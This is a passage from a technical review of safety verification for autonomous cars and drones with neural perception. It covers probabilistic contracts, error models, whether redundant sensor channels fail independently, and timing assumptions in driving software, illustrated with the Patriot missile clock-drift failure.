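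ScenicProver describes the environment in Scenic, a programming language whose programs define a random distribution of scenes, such as the weather and the width of the car ahead. Each piece of evidence gives a lower bound on the probability that a contract holds on a random run, together with a confidence level. There are three kinds of evidence:

- Tests: the tool simulates a fixed number of random runs, counts the successes and computes a standard statistical lower bound.
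- Proofs: the user supplies a proof, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, either accepts it (probability 1) or rejects it (probability 0).
- Assumptions: the user states a probability and a confidence level, based for example on a manufacturer's specification.

If n test runs produce no failures, the lower bound on the probability of success at confidence c is (1 − c)^(1/n). At 99.9% confidence, 688 runs without a failure establish a success probability of at least 99%, but establishing a failure rate below one in a million would take about 6.9 million. The number of tests has to be fixed beforehand, because a team that stopped as soon as the results looked good would overstate its confidence.

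When the tool composes two contracts, it applies the union bound to their probabilities and multiplies their confidence levels, so two results at 99.9% confidence give 99.8%. Multiplying the confidence levels assumes that the evidence for each contract was gathered independently. This assumption has little effect on the result, since applying the union bound to the chance that either estimate is wrong, which doesn't need independence, also gives 99.8%.

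Vin and colleagues also introduce an operator called weak merge, for a component that has different evidence in different conditions. If contract 1 is (A1, G1) and contract 2 is (A2, G2), the weak merge assumes that A1 or A2 holds and guarantees G1 or G2. It is most useful when G1 and G2 are the same. Suppose the team has proved the 3 m error bound for clear weather and tested it in rain and snow. Weak merge gives one contract for all weather, with probability:

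> p₁ × P(clear) + p₂ × P(not clear)

With a proof, p₁ is 1. If 40% of runs have clear weather and the tests establish that the contract holds on at least 95% of the rest, the merged contract holds on at least 97% of all runs. The tool doesn't need a value for P(clear). It samples scenes, counts each clear one as a success, and simulates only the others.

### The braking and drone studies

In the braking study, the car's distance estimate is the median of a radar, a laser and a camera reading. If the radar and laser readings are both within 0.1 m of the true distance, the median is too, however wrong the camera is. The radar and laser specifications both apply in the 35% of scenes where there is no rain or snow and the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide.

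The second study uses the wall-following drone, which must stay at least 1 m from the wall and the floor. The drone estimates its position from satellite signals and from a camera combined with motion sensors. The specifications apply when satellite reception is good and the wind is light, conditions that hold in 53% of scenes. Each row below used eight hours of simulation.

| Study and method | Runs counted | Runs that broke the tested contract | Lower bound for the system |
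|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, perception tested in all conditions | 3,594 | 220 | 91.55% |
| Braking, specifications used where they apply | 5,519 | 197 | 94.59% |
| Drone, whole drone tested in all conditions | 1,752 | 0 | 99.61% |
| Drone, specifications used where they apply | 3,718 | 0 | 99.81% |

The braking bounds have 99.8% confidence and the drone bounds have 99.9%. In the braking study, the method that used specifications gave a better bound after 15 minutes than the other method gave after eight hours.

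Vin and colleagues' published evidence shows that the 91.55% baseline tested only the perception contract and took the brakes' performance as given, although they describe it as testing the system as a monolith. A test of whether the car kept its distance might have produced a higher figure, because an estimate can be off by slightly more than 0.1 m without bringing the car too close. The study therefore shows that sensor specifications can save testing effort, but it doesn't compare contracts with testing the whole car.

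More simulation would not raise the braking bound much. Perception broke its contract on 197 of the 3,643 runs simulated in the uncovered conditions. Counting the covered scenes as successes, its observed success rate was 96.4%. Accounting for the brakes lowers this by another percentage point, so the bound can't be expected to rise far above 95.4%.

The drone never failed in either test, so its two bounds differ only because the second method could count more runs. About 2,000 of those runs were never simulated, and the method counts them as successes because the specifications applied. If the specifications failed on as few as 0.4% of the unsimulated runs, the gain would disappear.

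All four figures depend on assumptions that the researchers did not test in these studies. They assumed that the sensors always meet their specifications in the stated conditions, that the speedometer is exact, and that full braking slows the car as expected at least 99% of the time. They made a similar assumption about how closely the drone follows its commands. They modelled each distance sensor, including the camera, as the true distance plus an artificial error, so the braking study did not include a real perception network. They state that the results are sound only for the simulated system and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

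The researchers spent significant time writing the braking proofs by hand, but used the AI tool Claude Code to write the drone proofs in a few minutes. Lean checked both sets of proofs against statements that ScenicProver had generated from the contracts, so an error by Claude Code could not have led Lean to accept a proof of a false statement.

### From error rates to a model of the loop

ScenicProver needs a contract for perception before it can combine anything. Other researchers skip the contract and put the network's measured errors into a model of the whole loop, as Păsăreanu and colleagues did for the TaxiNet monitor. A confusion matrix records these errors, with a row for each true state that shows how often the network gives each answer. At each step, the model draws the network's answer at random from the row for the true state, the controller chooses a command, and the vehicle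 moves before the next draw. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present one, and a model checker can compute the probability that it reaches an error.

*Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a thesis chapter adapted from papers by Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021 and 2023), considers a car approaching a crosswalk. The car must stop there if a pedestrian is waiting and must not stop otherwise. Developers often tune detectors for the highest recall, which is the share of pedestrians detected. But this tuning also makes the detector report more pedestrians that aren't there, so the car stops when it shouldn't. In the model, the highest recall doesn't always give the best chance of meeting the full requirement. This result depends on counting a needless stop as a violation, though it may be less serious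 than failing to stop for a person.

The researchers then tested a lidar detector on 6,019 scans from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. It found about 63% of the labelled pedestrians. That figure is too harsh a measure for planning, which depends only on whether anyone is there, not how many people there are. Counting a whole ring around the car as correct if the detector finds any pedestrian in it is too lenient, since that pedestrian may be behind the car. The researchers therefore divided each ring into patches about as wide as a car. The resulting probabilities fell between those from the other two methods, but all were far below the 1 − 10⁻⁶ or better that such applications often require.

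The model draws a new, independent error at every step. If the detector misses a pedestrian 37% of the time, the chance of ten misses in a row is then about 1 in 20,000. But the detector may miss a pedestrian in dark clothing or partly behind a sign every time, so the real chance could be much higher and the model can make the car look safer than it is. The model can also make the car look more dangerous than it is, because it ignores tracking, which lets a real car remember a pedestrian it has already seen.

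### Separate error rates for day and night

A single table also averages over conditions. Watson, Alur and colleagues divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025). The network put the aircraft's heading in the correct band on 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. They built a separate Markov chain for each set and linked the chains in sequences of 20-step scenarios. In the table below, the aircraft starts centred and pointing straight with probability at least 90%, and an error means exceeding the 8 m or 35° limit.

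| Lighting in the two scenarios | Worst-case probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table overstates the risk in bright light about tenfold and understates it in the dark by almost half.

A further rule covers sequences whose length and order nobody knows in advance. It needs a condition φ on the possible starting states with two properties. Whenever φ holds at the start of a scenario, the probability of an error in that scenario must be at most ε, and φ must hold again at the end for the runs without an error. Then:

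> P(an error within k scenarios) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

The scenarios need not be independent, because φ specifies what each scenario must guarantee for the next. For TaxiNet in bright light, the researchers proved the rule's conditions with ε = 1%, so the bound is 9.6% after ten scenarios and 63% after a hundred. For bright and dark scenarios in any order, they used ε = 30.6%, which gives a bound of 84% after five. These bounds can be well above the true probability.

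In the same study, a simulated model racing car had an error probability of up to 33.8% over four left turns, but only 6.9% over four right turns and zero over four straight sections. A designer could therefore restrict the car to clockwise tracks until its left turns improve. Watson and colleagues warn that these percentages come from highly simplified models.

The probabilities in the tables are uncertain because each table comes from a limited number of images. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) replaces each probability with an interval, such as 88% to 94%, and computes the probability of a safe run under the worst values in the intervals. It reports this probability separately from the confidence that the intervals contain the true values.

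They also compute a third figure, the probability that the network's error rates in a new environment fall inside the old intervals. To do this, they start from an initial belief about the new rates and update it with new data. Wider intervals are more likely to include the new rates, but they lower the guaranteed probability of a safe run. Peper and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic task and a simulated car climbing a hill, and found that it could reliably tell a changed environment from the original one.

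### Error bounds from calibration data

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a network's past errors to bound its next one. Suppose a team has 999 images with known distances that it did not use for training. It measures the network's error on each and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If the 990th is 3 m, the error on a new image will be at most 3 m with probability at least 99%.

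The argument depends only on ranks, so it makes no assumption about how the network works. If the new image comes from the same conditions as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 99% chance of being in the first 990 places, which means it is no larger than the 990th smallest calibration error. With n calibration images and a permitted failure rate δ, the bound is the error in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. A 99.99% bound needs at least 9,999 calibration images.

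This gives a per-input rate averaged over all conditions, so the network could still fail on most images taken at dusk. To get a per-run rate, the team can record 999 whole runs and rank the largest error from each. The resulting error bound then holds for every frame of a new run with probability at least 99%, and the union bound can use that per-run rate.

Feedback can break the assumption that the new images resemble the calibration images, even if the weather, the roads and the network stay the same. Suppose the team calibrates on recordings of human drivers, who start braking 80 m from an obstacle. The automatic car brakes at about 47 m, so at short range it is moving faster than the human drivers were, and its images may be more blurred. Its errors can then exceed the bound. If the team then makes the car brake earlier, the images change again and the new bound may not fit them either.

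One solution is to fix the controller first and then calibrate on runs it drives. Each run then includes the effects of feedback, and a new run under the same conditions is comparable with the recorded ones. But any change to the planner or brakes requires a new calibration, which removes one of the main advantages of separate contracts.

Another solution is to bound the error separately for each true state, as the confusion matrices do. A new controller then changes how often the car visits each state, but not the error rate in that state. This works only if the state includes everything that affects the errors, such as speed, which blurs the image. The team also needs enough images from every state, including dangerous ones that a careful driver rarely reaches.

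## Can the failure rates of separate components be multiplied?

The union bound adds failure rates and doesn't require failures to be independent, but the sum is never smaller than the largest rate in it. Perception fails far more often than a safety case allows, so designers add redundant channels, each made up of one or more sensors and the software that interprets them. One channel might use cameras while another uses radar and lidar. If the car brakes when either detects an obstacle, a collision requires both to miss it. Multiplying the two channels' failure rates gives the correct rate of joint misses only if the channels fail independently.

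### Why safety arguments multiply

Some safety targets are too strict to test directly. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so running one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. Running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini recalled that a requirement of fewer than one failure in a billion hours had also prompted their paper of twenty years earlier, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. There they had argued that critical software often has to be more dependable than anyone can demonstrate.

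If two channels fail independently, their failure rates can be multiplied, so a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires a rate of only about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ from each, or one failure in 32,000 hours. A team could show this at 95% confidence with about 95,000 failure-free hours per channel, compared with three billion hours for testing the pair directly.

Butler and Finelli give a similar example with three programs that run once a second and vote on the result. If each program fails on one execution in a million and the failures are independent, the system fails about once in 90 million hours. Without independence, the probability that the system fails in a given hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

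### Hard scenes

The product can be wrong even when the channels share no parts, because some scenes are harder than others. Suppose 1% of scenes are hard, each channel misses the obstacle in 10% of those, and neither channel ever misses it in the others. In a million scenes:

- 10,000 scenes are hard, and each channel misses the obstacle in 1,000 of them, a rate of 1 in 1,000.
- The product of the two rates predicts one scene in which both miss.
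- In the hard scenes, the second channel misses 10% of the 1,000 obstacles that the first one missed, so both miss 100.

The real rate is 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the product of the channels' separate failure rates. The channels fail independently within each scene, but a miss by one is evidence that the scene is hard, which makes a miss by another more likely.

David Eckhardt and Larry Lee published the general version of this model in 1985, for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Let θ be the probability that a channel fails on a given scene, which varies from scene to scene. Then:

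> P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The mean of θ is the failure rate of one channel, so the first term is the product. The product is exact only if every scene is equally hard.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later let the difficulty of a scene differ between the two channels. The extra term then becomes the covariance between the two difficulties, which can be negative. If low sun is hard only for the camera and spray is hard only for the lidar, the channels might fail together less often than the product of their failure rates implies. The argument for combining different sensors depends on this possibility.

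### Common causes

Reliability engineers often describe shared failures with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures have a common cause that disables both channels. If each channel fails with a small probability p:

> P(both fail) ≈ βp + p²

The table applies this to the target of one failure in a billion hours.

| β | Time between joint failures, if each channel fails once in 32,000 hours | Time between failures that each channel needs to meet the target |
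|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion hours | 32,000 hours |
| 1% | 3.2 million hours | 10 million hours |
| 10% | 320,000 hours | 100 million hours |

Even with β at 1%, the common-cause term is about 300 times as large as p². Reducing each channel's failure rate tenfold then reduces the joint rate only about tenfold. The hard-scene example behaves like a system with β of about 10%.

Even carefully duplicated mechanical parts can fail from a common cause. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

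### Do independently written programs fail independently?

Knight and Leveson's 1986 study tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

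The programs were reliable individually, with an average failure rate of 0.07%, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities shared faults, and some of these came from misunderstandings of geometry. For example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of 0° and forgot that 180° also counts.

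Knight and Leveson found that redundancy improved reliability in their experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.004% for groups of three voting programs, about 18 times better than a single program. Multiplying the programs' individual rates would have predicted roughly 0.0001%, an improvement of more than 600 times.

Knight and Leveson were replying to Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent the method, and his former students. These critics argued that the study's programs were developed too casually and tested inadequately, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment, in which teams rarely made identical mistakes. Knight and Leveson answered that different mistakes can still make programs fail on the same input, so only a test of the failures can settle the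 question, and they could find no such test in the published papers. They added that NASA researchers had since tested 20 programs developed by a method close to the critics' own and had also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson's own result covers one small problem, and they said they did not know whether it extends to others.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Using the same specification, they obtained 48 acceptable programs from five agent systems in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Many programs made the same mistake of using the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them. Changing the agent or the language often made no difference,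 and many pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting in groups of three lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this reduction came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the individual programs would have averaged about 173 failures.

### Measurements on perception networks

Two perception networks can also learn the same mistakes. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured the correlation ρ between the errors of pairs of small image classifiers. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the networks fail on exactly the same images. For small failure rates, ρ plays the same part as β:

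> P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

Networks trained on the same images had correlations of about 0.71 on handwritten letters and 0.74 on small photographs. Training them on separate images lowered these to about 0.58 and 0.65, while using different architectures made almost no difference. A training penalty pushed the correlation on letters below 0.3, but accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. Networks that viewed the same digit from different angles had a correlation of about 0.25. These were toy tasks, and the researchers caution that the figures don't apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar. Still, the product was wrong by a factor of 100 in the hard-scene example, where the correlation was only 0.1.

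In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same real driving scenes from nuScenes and recorded which detectors found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The miss rates and products below follow from their published shares.

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Product of the two | Both miss |
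|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

Overall, the correlation between misses is about 0.4. Distance explains only part of it, because in every distance band the two detectors miss the same object more often than the product of their miss rates predicts. The sensors still complement each other, since lidar alone found 22.4% of the objects and the camera alone found 8.6%. The camera was especially useful for small objects such as traffic cones.

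These rates are much higher than a car's rate of dangerous misses would be, because they count each object in each frame separately, include distant objects, and treat a detection as a miss if it overlaps the object's true position too little. They also depend on which two detectors are used. The joint miss rate is only about 1.5 times the product, but it could not have exceeded 1.9 times, because the two detectors can't both miss more objects than lidar alone does. If the correlation stayed at 0.4 while each channel's miss rate fell to 1 in 1,000, the joint rate would be about 400 times the product. Whether the correlation would stay the same can't be determined from this data.

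### How the car industry uses independence

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades safety requirements from ASIL A, the least strict, to ASIL D. A team may split an ASIL D requirement into two redundant ASIL B requirements if the components that meet them are sufficiently independent. For example, a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel might each have to meet an ASIL B requirement to detect obstacles. The team must analyse whether a shared cause could make both channels fail, or whether a failure in one could spread to the other.

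ASIL decomposition in ISO 26262 resembles multiplying failure rates, but for software the levels specify how rigorous the development must be and don't set a failure rate. The target for random hardware failures also stays the same after a split. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so it doesn't directly cover a network that works as designed and still misses a pedestrian.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), a paper from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, argues that direct validation would need more than a billion hours of driving, equivalent to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. The paper therefore assumes "one sided independence", meaning that two sensors' joint error rate is at most a small constant times the product of their separate error rates. Mobileye later described a design in which a camera subsystem and a radar-lidar subsystem perceive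 the road separately.

The physical argument for this assumption is that the sensors fail in different conditions. Radar works in bad weather, but irrelevant metal objects can confuse it, while a camera has the opposite strengths. Fog, rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but the paper argues that the camera would tend to miss real objects while lidar would tend to report objects that aren't there.

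The lidar part of this argument is weaker because thick fog also shortens lidar's range, so lidar can miss a real car in the same fog that hides it from the camera. A car that brakes when either channel reports an obstacle also brakes for false detections from either one. Requiring both channels to agree would remove many false detections, but then a miss by either channel would be enough to cause a collision.

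Radar and lidar can also share a weakness. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), their algorithms sometimes struggle to separate stationary objects from the background, so both are more likely to miss one. The same paper notes that a slippery road impairs steering and braking together, so braking may not make up for a steering failure. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds software faults that freeze or delay sensor data before the car combines it.

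Channels may share other causes of failure besides the weather. A power failure or an overheated computer can stop both, and an outdated map can cause errors in both. If the same team decides which objects to label for both networks, both may learn to ignore an unusual object the team left out, such as an overturned lorry. Engineers can give each channel its own power supply and computer, but both channels will always observe the same scene.

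### What evidence could support an independence claim?

Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that proving the correlation between two channels is low enough takes essentially as much data as testing the whole system directly. In their best case, showing that perception is much safer than a human driver takes 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent channels would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 between them raises it to about 37 billion.

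A long test without joint failures can be misleading too. Butler and Finelli describe programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would estimate the system's failure rate at about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when the real rate is about 10⁻⁷. Experiments can therefore refute independence at failure rates high enough to observe, but they can't confirm it at the rates that safety targets require.

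It is more practical to look for particular shared causes and test them deliberately. A team can cut a power supply, freeze a data stream, or drive both channels through fog and low sun. In the hard-scene example, random testing would show one joint miss per 10,000 scenes, while testing only hard scenes would show one per 100. The team could then multiply the hard-scene rate by the share of hard scenes to estimate the overall rate. This requires knowing which scenes are hard and how common they are, and it misses causes that nobody thought of. Labelled recordings can also undercount joint misses, because an object that neither sensor registered may never receive a label.

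Without assuming independence, a team can still claim that both channels fail together no more often than the more reliable one fails. If each channel has run 95,000 hours without failure, the team can claim a rate of about one joint failure in 32,000 hours, the same as for a single channel.

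## What do the proofs assume about timing?

The braking example assumes 0.1 s between frames and at most 0.5 s before the brakes act. Software can miss these times even when every value it computes is correct. If the delay grows from 0.5 s to 0.6 s, the car travels another 2 m before it brakes. This raises the total distance from 48.3 m to 50.3 m, so braking at an estimated 50 m no longer prevents a collision. The 1.7 m of slack allows only about 83 ms of extra delay.

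Proofs about control loops usually rely on five timing assumptions:

- Fixed sampling period: measurements arrive at regular intervals, such as every 0.1 s.
- Bounded delay: a command takes effect within a known time of the measurement behind it.
- Bounded jitter: the period and the delay vary only slightly from one cycle to the next.
- Fresh data in the right order: the controller uses the latest measurement. If it receives a distance estimate that is 0.3 s old, a car at 20 m/s is already 6 m closer to the obstacle, which is twice the permitted error.
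- Synchronised clocks: components agree on when each measurement happened. If the camera's clock is 50 ms off the lidar's, a car crossing at 20 m/s appears in two places a metre apart.

### Why a late command can make a car weave

In steering, a delay can make the whole loop unstable. Consider the steering controller from the Lyapunov example, now with perfect estimates, so that the car's offset x from the lane centre changes at the rate −k·x. A computer measures x every h seconds and holds its command until the next one. If each command takes effect at once, every period multiplies the offset by 1 − kh, and the offset shrinks to zero as long as h is below 2/k. If each command takes effect one period late, the offset follows a different equation:

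> x(n+1) = x(n) − kh·x(n−1)

With one period of delay, the offset shrinks only if the sampling period h is below 1/k, which is half the limit without delay. For example, if k = 2 per second and h = 0.6 s, a car that starts 1 m off centre moves to −0.2 m and then to 0.04 m without the delay. With the delay, its offsets are −0.2, −1.4, −1.16, 0.52 and 1.91 m, and the swings keep growing.

Proofs that treat the controller as continuous leave out the effects of sampling. *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* (2026) compares control laws that have a proven deadline for reaching their target. One of these laws finished late when it started far from the target and was sampled every 0.031 time units. A version with capped gain (how strongly it reacts to an error) met the deadline, but it gets ever closer to the target without reaching it exactly.

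### Timing as a contract

Control engineers and software engineers often work separately. Derler, Lee and colleagues (2013) proposed contracts between them in *Cyber-physical system design contracts*. The control engineer proves that the loop works under any timing the contract allows, and the software engineer makes the code keep to that timing. In the basic rule, A is the assumption that the timing stays within the contract, M1 is the controller and the vehicle, and M2 is the software and its computer.

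Al Khatib, Girard and Dang (2018), in *Timing Contracts for Multi-Core Embedded Control Systems*, restate four of these contracts:

| Contract | When the computer measures | When the command takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero execution time | Every h seconds | At the same instant |
| Logical execution time | Every h seconds | Exactly one period later |
| Deadline execution time | Every h seconds | Any time before a deadline no later than the next measurement |
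| Timing tolerance | Within a set margin after each nominal instant | Within a set margin of a nominal delay |

The first is almost impossible to implement, because computation takes time. Al Khatib and colleagues use a more general contract that covers or approximates all four. If sₙ is the time of measurement n and aₙ is the time its command takes effect, the contract requires:

> τ_min ≤ aₙ − sₙ ≤ τ_max
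> h_min ≤ sₙ₊₁ − sₙ ≤ h_max

Each command must also take effect no later than the next measurement. To check stability, their algorithm takes a set of starting states and computes every state the system could reach under any permitted timing. If the set reached after some number of cycles fits inside a shrunken copy of an earlier set, the system converges. They applied this to a system that behaves like a cart with slight friction moving to a target position. In about two seconds, the algorithm showed that the system is stable for any delay from 0.1 to 0.35 s and any period from 0.3 to 0.85 s, even if both change every cycle. *Verification and Synthesis of Timing Contracts for Embedded Controllers*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, also computes timing contracts that keep a given controller stable.

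The software engineer must then find a schedule that meets the contract. Al Khatib and colleagues treat this as a game in which the scheduler chooses when to measure, compute and act, and an opponent chooses how long each computation takes within known limits. In one example, two tasks may each need 0.25 s of computation at least once every 0.35 s, and a third may need 0.1 s at least once every 0.2 s. No schedule exists on one processor, since the first two tasks alone could need 0.5 s in every 0.35 s. On two processors, a program found a schedule in 10 seconds, although the tasks can take up about 96% of the processors' time.

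The method applies to linear systems. It excludes the braking example because the delay can exceed the period: frames arrive every 0.1 s, but the brakes respond up to 0.5 s later. Al Khatib and colleagues list other methods that can handle such delays. Their contract covers only one loop with one clock. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) addresses controllers stacked in layers, where each layer has its own clock. Each layer's contract assumes limits on the layer's period and on the age of the data it reads. A separate timing component guarantees both limits through the network and clock synchronisation.

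### Delays in real driving software

A driving pipeline makes all five assumptions hard to meet. Its cameras may deliver 40 or more frames a second while the lidar delivers ten scans, so the software has to pair measurements taken at different moments. Perception takes longer on a crowded street because a tracker has to match every detected object with earlier ones. Components also share processors and memory, so one can slow another without sending it a message, and a network that met its time limit when tested alone may miss it after integration.

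He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured these delays on a full-size automated vehicle. The vehicle ran Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system whose components exchange messages through the robotics framework ROS 2.

| Stage | Mean time | Of which ROS 2 communication |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | 91 ms | 76 ms |
| Localisation | 31 ms | 12 ms |
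| Perception | 281 ms | 169 ms |
| Planning | 119 ms | 112 ms |
| Total | 522 ms | 369 ms |

About 70% of the delay came from moving data between components. The total excludes the time to capture the image and for the brakes to act. The braking example allows a whole delay of at most 583 ms, so an average run would leave only about 60 ms for these two steps.

He and Shi also report a 99th percentile of 1,037 ms and a maximum of 1,418 ms, but they got these totals by adding the corresponding figures for the four stages. The stages may not all be slowest on the same run, so the slowest actual run may have been quicker. If a delay of 1,418 ms occurred, the planner would have to brake for obstacles an estimated 67 m away, even if the brakes acted instantly, but the perception contract covers obstacles only within 60 m.

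The fixed-period assumption also failed on the vehicle. Its lidar scanned about ten times a second, but localisation averaged only 7.5 results a second. If the distance estimates arrived at that rate, the car would travel 2.7 m between them instead of 2 m. On a separate test board, one of the standard message services lost 2.0% to 2.4% of camera messages.

He and Shi then replaced ROS 2 communication in the localisation stage with shared memory, which raised that stage's output to 9.5 results a second. They estimate that the same change throughout would cut the mean delay to 290 ms, but they did not build that version, and all the vehicle figures come from one car. Their design overwrites unread frames so that a component always gets the newest one. A contract for it would need to limit how many frames in a row the component can skip.

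The scheduler, the program that decides which code runs next, also affects timing. *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* (2024) ran a simulated version of Autoware on a small computer and timed the path from the lidar sensors to the collision estimator. The path was 2.6 times slower under ROS 2's default scheduler than under one based on established real-time methods.

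### A brake assistant that drops frames

Besides arriving late, data can be lost or paired wrongly, as sometimes happened in the brake assistant that Menard, Goens and colleagues (2019) studied in *Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR*. AUTOSAR, a consortium that sets software standards for cars, supplies the assistant as a demonstration for its Adaptive Platform, which is meant for demanding applications such as automated driving. The assistant has five components. One sends a video frame about every 50 ms, and the other four pass it on, find the lane, detect vehicles in that lane and decide whether to brake.

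Each component wakes every 50 ms and reads a buffer that holds one item. If two frames arrive between readings, the second overwrites the first. The component that detects vehicles can combine a frame with the lane position from a different frame, which makes the pair incorrect even though each input is correct.

The researchers ran the unmodified program 20 times on the same hardware and counted dropped and mismatched inputs. The error rate ranged from 0.018% to 22.25%, with a mean of 5.60%. They attribute the spread mainly to the offsets between the components' timers, which depend on when each component starts. A team that started the program once and tested it for a long time could therefore measure an error rate a thousand times lower than the rate after the next start. The program is a demonstration that was never meant for real cars, but its components communicate in the way the standard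 provides.

Menard and colleagues found three causes of nondeterminism in the AUTOSAR Adaptive Platform itself. Parallel threads within a component can run in different orders, a component may handle incoming messages in any order, and the network's delivery times are unpredictable. AUTOSAR's "deterministic client" specification addressed only the first cause, and later releases removed the client, according to *An Investigation of the AUTOSAR Adaptive Platform from an Industry Perspective* (2026).

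### The Patriot at Dhahran

A timing assumption can also be about how long a system has been running. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. The US General Accounting Office investigated the failure.

According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the designers expected the Patriot to defend against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, and to stay in one place for only a few hours. Its radar found a target, predicted where the target would appear next, and examined only that area, called the range gate. The prediction used the target's velocity and the time, which the computer counted in tenths of a second. Converting this count to seconds in a 24-bit register introduced an error of about a ten-millionth of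 a second per tick, which accumulated for as long as the computer ran. This error shifted the range gate, and the shift was larger for faster targets. A Scud flew at about Mach 5.

| Hours of running | Clock error | Shift in the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

After about 20 hours of continuous running, the target fell outside the range gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Restarting it would have taken 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock.

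On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army had Israeli measurements showing a 20% shift after eight hours. Officials assumed that other users didn't run their batteries for that long and did not calculate when tracking would fail. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" but didn't say how many hours that meant, and the new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. A contract with the assumption "running for less than 20 hours" would have given the operators a condition they could check with a watch.

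### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy for jitter is the logical execution time contract. A component reads its inputs at the start of each period and publishes its output at the end, even if it finished early. The delay is then always one period, and the control engineer can include it in the model of the vehicle, as *ROTEC* (2022) does with a general version of the delayed steering equation above. Because each output comes one period after the inputs it depends on, the method also rules out zero-delay loops. The drawback is extra delay. Four stages in a row with periods of 0.1 s always take 0.4 s, even if the computation needs only 0.05 s.

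Time-triggered designs run every computation and message in the network on a fixed timetable. They need synchronised clocks. Each slot must be long enough for the slowest case, so processors are often idle. Adding a component can require a new timetable.

Menard and colleagues instead gave each message a timestamp and made components process messages in timestamp order. Their framework uses reactors, the programming model behind the language Lingua Franca. Suppose a component receives a message with timestamp t. The sender had a deadline D for its computation, the network takes at most L, and the clocks differ by at most E. The receiver waits until its clock reaches:

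> t + D + L + E

By then, any message with an earlier timestamp has arrived. The researchers set deadlines of 5, 25, 25 and 5 ms for the last four components of the brake assistant and allowed 5 ms for each message. All four ran on one computer, so E was zero. The new version ran correctly, but every frame takes 70 ms to reach the braking component, even if the other components finish early. If a computation overruns its deadline, the software reports an error where the original would have silently dropped a frame. The deadlines were estimates, not proven limits.

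Engineers who keep the timers can calculate the longest delay along a chain of tasks. If task i runs every Tᵢ seconds and finishes at most Rᵢ seconds after it starts a cycle, data may just miss one cycle at each stage and have to wait for the next:

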